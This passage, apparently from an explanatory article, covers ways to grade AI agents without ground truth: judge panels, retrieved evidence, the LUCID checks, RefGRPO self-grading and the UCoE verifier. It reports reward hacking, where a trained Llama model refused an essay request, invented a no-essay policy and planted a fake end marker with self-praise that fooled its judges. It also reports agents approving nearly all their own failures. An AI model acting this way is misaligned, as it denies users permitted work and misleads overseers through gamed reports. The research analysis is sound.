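| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Average of the three GPT judges | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Best combination of the three, fitted to the true answers | 0.42 | 0.30 |
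| A checker that consulted retrieved evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 |

The larger GPT models were more accurate than the smallest one, but their errors also resembled Haiku's more closely. Only the checker with retrieved evidence met the requirements for both accuracy and independence from Haiku's errors.

The checkers differed in the same way when each was used to correct the stored grades. The grades' correlation with the truth was 0.22 before correction, 0.32 after correction by GPT-5.4, and 0.81 after correction with the retrieved evidence. The evidence-based correction withdrew approval from 123 of the 144 answers that Haiku had approved, while keeping all 15 correct ones. Withdrawing 123 approvals at random would have removed about 13 of the correct answers.

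Factual questions suit retrieval unusually well, because a document that contains the answer is close to an answer key. The experiment supports using outside evidence where it exists, but it doesn't show how well this would work for essays or for advice, such as whether a client should have changed careers, where no document contains the answer. The judges also had a hard task, because very few of the answers were correct and the judges could rely only on their own knowledge.

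### Why more judges don't mean more votes

Several model judges are useful if they make different mistakes. But models learn from much of the same text, so if a wrong date is common online, they may all learn it and approve an answer that contains it.

Suppose *n* judges make errors of equal size, and the errors of every pair have a correlation of *c*. Averaging their scores reduces the error by as much as

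n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent judges would. The errors of the two strongest GPT judges had a correlation of 0.69. At that level, three judges are worth about 1.3 independent ones, and a hundred are worth about 1.4. When all three judges agreed in this experiment, they were right only 21% of the time.

Adding judges from the same family or with similar training therefore helps very little. A single judge with different information, such as search results or a program's output, can be more useful than a large panel.

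### Marking only the visible failures

Retrieved evidence isn't available for every task, but many wrong results leave some trace. For the agent that wrote database queries for BIRD, Asadolahi and colleagues built a correction method called LUCID, which lowers the grade of a stored query if it shows any of these signs:

- It crashes, times out or returns different results when run twice.
- It returns nothing, although the question expects an answer.
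- It searches for a name or phrase that isn't in the question, which suggests that the agent copied it from another memory.

LUCID has no access to the correct query. It doesn't rewrite the memory or get a new grade from a model, so it adds no model calls.

LUCID, the correction described earlier, raised accuracy on BIRD from 54.0% to 56.9%. It increased the benefit of having a memory from 1.6 points to 4.5. The two runs showed statistically significant gains of 1.9 and 3.9 points.

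The method misses many wrong queries, but 90% of the ones it flagged were wrong. Let *g* be the benefit of lowering a wrong memory's grade and *h* the harm of lowering a right one's. Flagging helps on average if

0.9g > 0.1h,

so a mistaken flag would have to do nine times as much harm as a correct flag does good before the method stopped paying off. A check can therefore be useful even if it finds only some of the failures.

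Asadolahi and colleagues argue that LUCID meets the independence requirement by design, because it is based on what a query does rather than on the model's beliefs. They measured how often its flags were right, but they don't report the correlation between its errors and the agent's on BIRD.

Similar checks exist for less structured work, such as research reports. A program can test whether each cited source exists, and a checker can look for the claim in the source. Failing either check is a good reason not to copy a report, though passing both doesn't make it good.

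### Teaching the agent to grade itself

Another option is to train the agent's judgement on real outcomes while they are available, then let the agent continue without them. *Closing the Reflection Gap* (Zhu, 2026) tested this with a method called RefGRPO.

In this experiment, the agent also writes database queries. After seeing the result of its query, it says whether it thinks the answer is correct. Ordinary training rewards only correct answers, so an attempt that fails earns nothing even if the agent honestly admits the failure. RefGRPO adds a bonus of 0.1 whenever the agent's verdict matches the real outcome:

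| | Agent says "correct" | Agent says "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Answer is wrong | 0 | 0.1 |

The bonus applies for the first two-thirds of training, after which the agent trains only on whether its answers are correct.

Zhu then removed the real outcomes and rewarded the agent according to its own verdicts. Only the parts of its output that dealt with the task received training updates, not the verdicts themselves. These are the results for a model with three billion parameters:

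| Earlier training | Accuracy before self-grading | Accuracy after self-grading |
|---|---|---|
| With the calibration bonus | 67.1% | 69.9% |
| Without the bonus | 68.3% | 68.8% |

Without the bonus, the agent soon labeled nearly every attempt a success. Almost every attempt then earned the same reward, so GRPO provided little training signal. The agent trained with the bonus labeled about 83% of its attempts successful, which left enough variation in reward for it to keep improving.

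The self-graded phase lasted only two epochs, so we don't know whether the agent's verdicts would have stayed useful for longer. Because the verdicts and the queries come from the same weights, training on the queries can also change the verdicts, as happened to the agent without the bonus.

The word "calibrated" also overstates how well these agents found their mistakes. In an analysis of the small model, agents trained with RefGRPO recognised at most 30% of their failures, compared with 26% for ordinary training. The accuracy of their reports of failure improved more, from 76.3% to at least 98.7%. As with LUCID, accurate warnings were useful even though the agents missed most failures.

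A larger model, with seven billion parameters, looks worse on this point. Zhu reports that RefGRPO reduced the share of its "wrong" verdicts that were mistaken from 44.4% to 7.7%. But the reported averages imply that the model gave that verdict in fewer than 2% of cases. It rarely rejected correct answers, but it also approved about 94% of its failures, up from about 85% with ordinary training. Zhu didn't test self-graded training on this model, but an agent that approves almost everything would have little to learn from its own verdicts.

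### Can a rubric replace a test?

For essays and other open-ended work, developers often give a judge model a *rubric*, a list of criteria to score separately. A rubric makes the criteria visible, but a model still decides whether the work meets them.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier—Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks*, built a system in which the criteria can change as the agent works. It is called Unified Co-Evolution, or UCoE, and it tests possible verifiers before using them:

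1. The system takes a response and makes a copy with one deliberate fault, such as a missing requirement, an unsupported claim or irrelevant material. The original should score higher.
2. A model proposes several verifiers, each with its own criteria and way of combining the scores.
3. The system measures how often each verifier prefers the original for each type of fault, and picks the one with the best result on its weakest type.
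4. The chosen verifier finds one weakness in the agent's draft, and the agent makes one revision. If the revision scores higher, the system returns it to the user and may store a general lesson.
5. At intervals, the model proposes new verifiers based on summaries of recent work. A new one takes over only if it also does better on the edited pairs.

Step 3 prevents a verifier's high detection rates on easy faults from hiding poor detection of another type. Suppose one verifier detects two types of fault 95% of the time but a third only 55%, while another detects all three 80% of the time. The first has the higher average, but UCoE would choose the second.

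The edited pairs serve the same purpose as the patches with known outcomes in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*. They are easier to make, but they show only that the verifier can find faults someone thought to plant.

Xu and colleagues compared each method's responses with those the same model wrote without feedback. A score of 50% means that a large judge model favored neither set overall.

| Feedback method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
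|---|---|---|
| A general judge model | 48.0% | 46.9% |
| A fixed rubric for each task | 48.7% | 48.1% |
| UCoE | 59.0% | 57.2% |

The general judge and the fixed rubrics made the responses slightly worse on average. UCoE helped, but most of its gain came from revising the current draft. On one benchmark, the full system scored 58.3%. It scored 56.6% with a verifier that never changed, 56.7% without stored lessons, and 50.8% with stored lessons alone and no revision step.

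The actors, the verifier and the final judge in the main experiments were all Qwen models, so they may share preferences. The results on three benchmarks with answers that a program can check are more convincing. UCoE raised the average score on these from 36.1% to 38.5%, compared with 35.2% for the general judge and 36.1% for the rubric. On programming problems, UCoE left the score unchanged at 21.6%, while the general judge lowered it to 16.9%.

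Xu and colleagues also note that the design uses the same verifier to find the fault, approve the revision and decide whether to store the lesson, so one bad judgement can affect all three.

### What happens when a model trains against a judge?

UCoE allows one revision per task, which gives the agent little chance to exploit the verifier, while training gives it thousands of chances. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens during training.

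In one experiment, smaller judges were trained to copy the scores, from 0 to 9, of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which was treated as the reference judge. Three other models were then trained to get high scores from the small judges, and the results were checked with the reference judge.

Some of the small judges gave a score immediately. Models trained against them eventually earned nearly perfect scores from those judges, but their scores from the reference judge rose and then fell. This happened with judges of every size, but later with larger ones. Giving a judge a rubric written by the reference judge raised agreement between the two from 87.8 to 89.7, where 100 is perfect agreement, but models still learned to exploit the judge.

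Other small judges reasoned before giving a score, and models trained against them earned high scores from the reference judge too. But when Liu and colleagues read the responses, they found that a Llama model had learned a trick that fooled both judges.

In one example, the user asked for a 350-word essay about habits that lead to success. The model refused and invented a policy against writing essays. It then added a fake end-of-response marker, followed by a note praising the refusal as correct. It used this strategy consistently in the 100 examples that Liu and colleagues inspected. They rewrote the judge's instructions several times to catch it, without success.

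The trick also worked on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, where GPT-4.1 judged the responses. On creative writing, this eight-billion-parameter model scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A high score from a model judge can therefore be misleading even if that judge wasn't used in training, so people need to read at least some of the responses.

A judge's agreement score on ordinary responses was also a poor predictor of how reliable it would be in training. The judge with a rubric, which answered immediately, scored 89.7, and the best judge that reasoned first scored 89.3, but the models trained with them behaved very differently. Neither test included the kind of response a model produces after a thousand rounds of training to score well with its judge.

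### How far can the agent influence each substitute?

This table lists the substitutes roughly by how much an agent can influence them, from least to most. The order doesn't rank them by accuracy, because a substitute the agent can't influence can still be wrong.

| Substitute | How the agent could influence the verdict |
|---|---|
| The later outcome of an event | By taking actions that change the event |
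| Evidence retrieved by a separate checker | By writing pages that the checker later finds, or choosing its sources |
| Checks for visible faults | By avoiding the symptom, for example by returning a plausible table instead of an empty one |
| A frozen judge or panel, with or without a rubric | By writing whatever the judges score highly |
| A verifier that changes with the agent | In the same way, and also through the past work that shapes new versions of the verifier |
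| Self-assessment trained on real outcomes | By issuing the verdict itself, with a judgement that may drift once the outcomes are gone |
| Untrained self-grading | By issuing the verdict itself, with nothing to correct it |

Whether an agent can influence a substitute for a deterministic outcome can depend on the task. An agent that forecasts tomorrow's temperature can't affect it. But if an agent predicts whether a customer will renew a contract and also writes to that customer, its messages could make the forecast come true, so the outcome would be a poor test of its forecasting.

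An agent also doesn't need a success or failure label for every attempt. If an essay cites a source that doesn't exist, the system can record a failure. When an essay passes every available check, the system can still mark its quality as unknown and exclude it from searches for successful examples.
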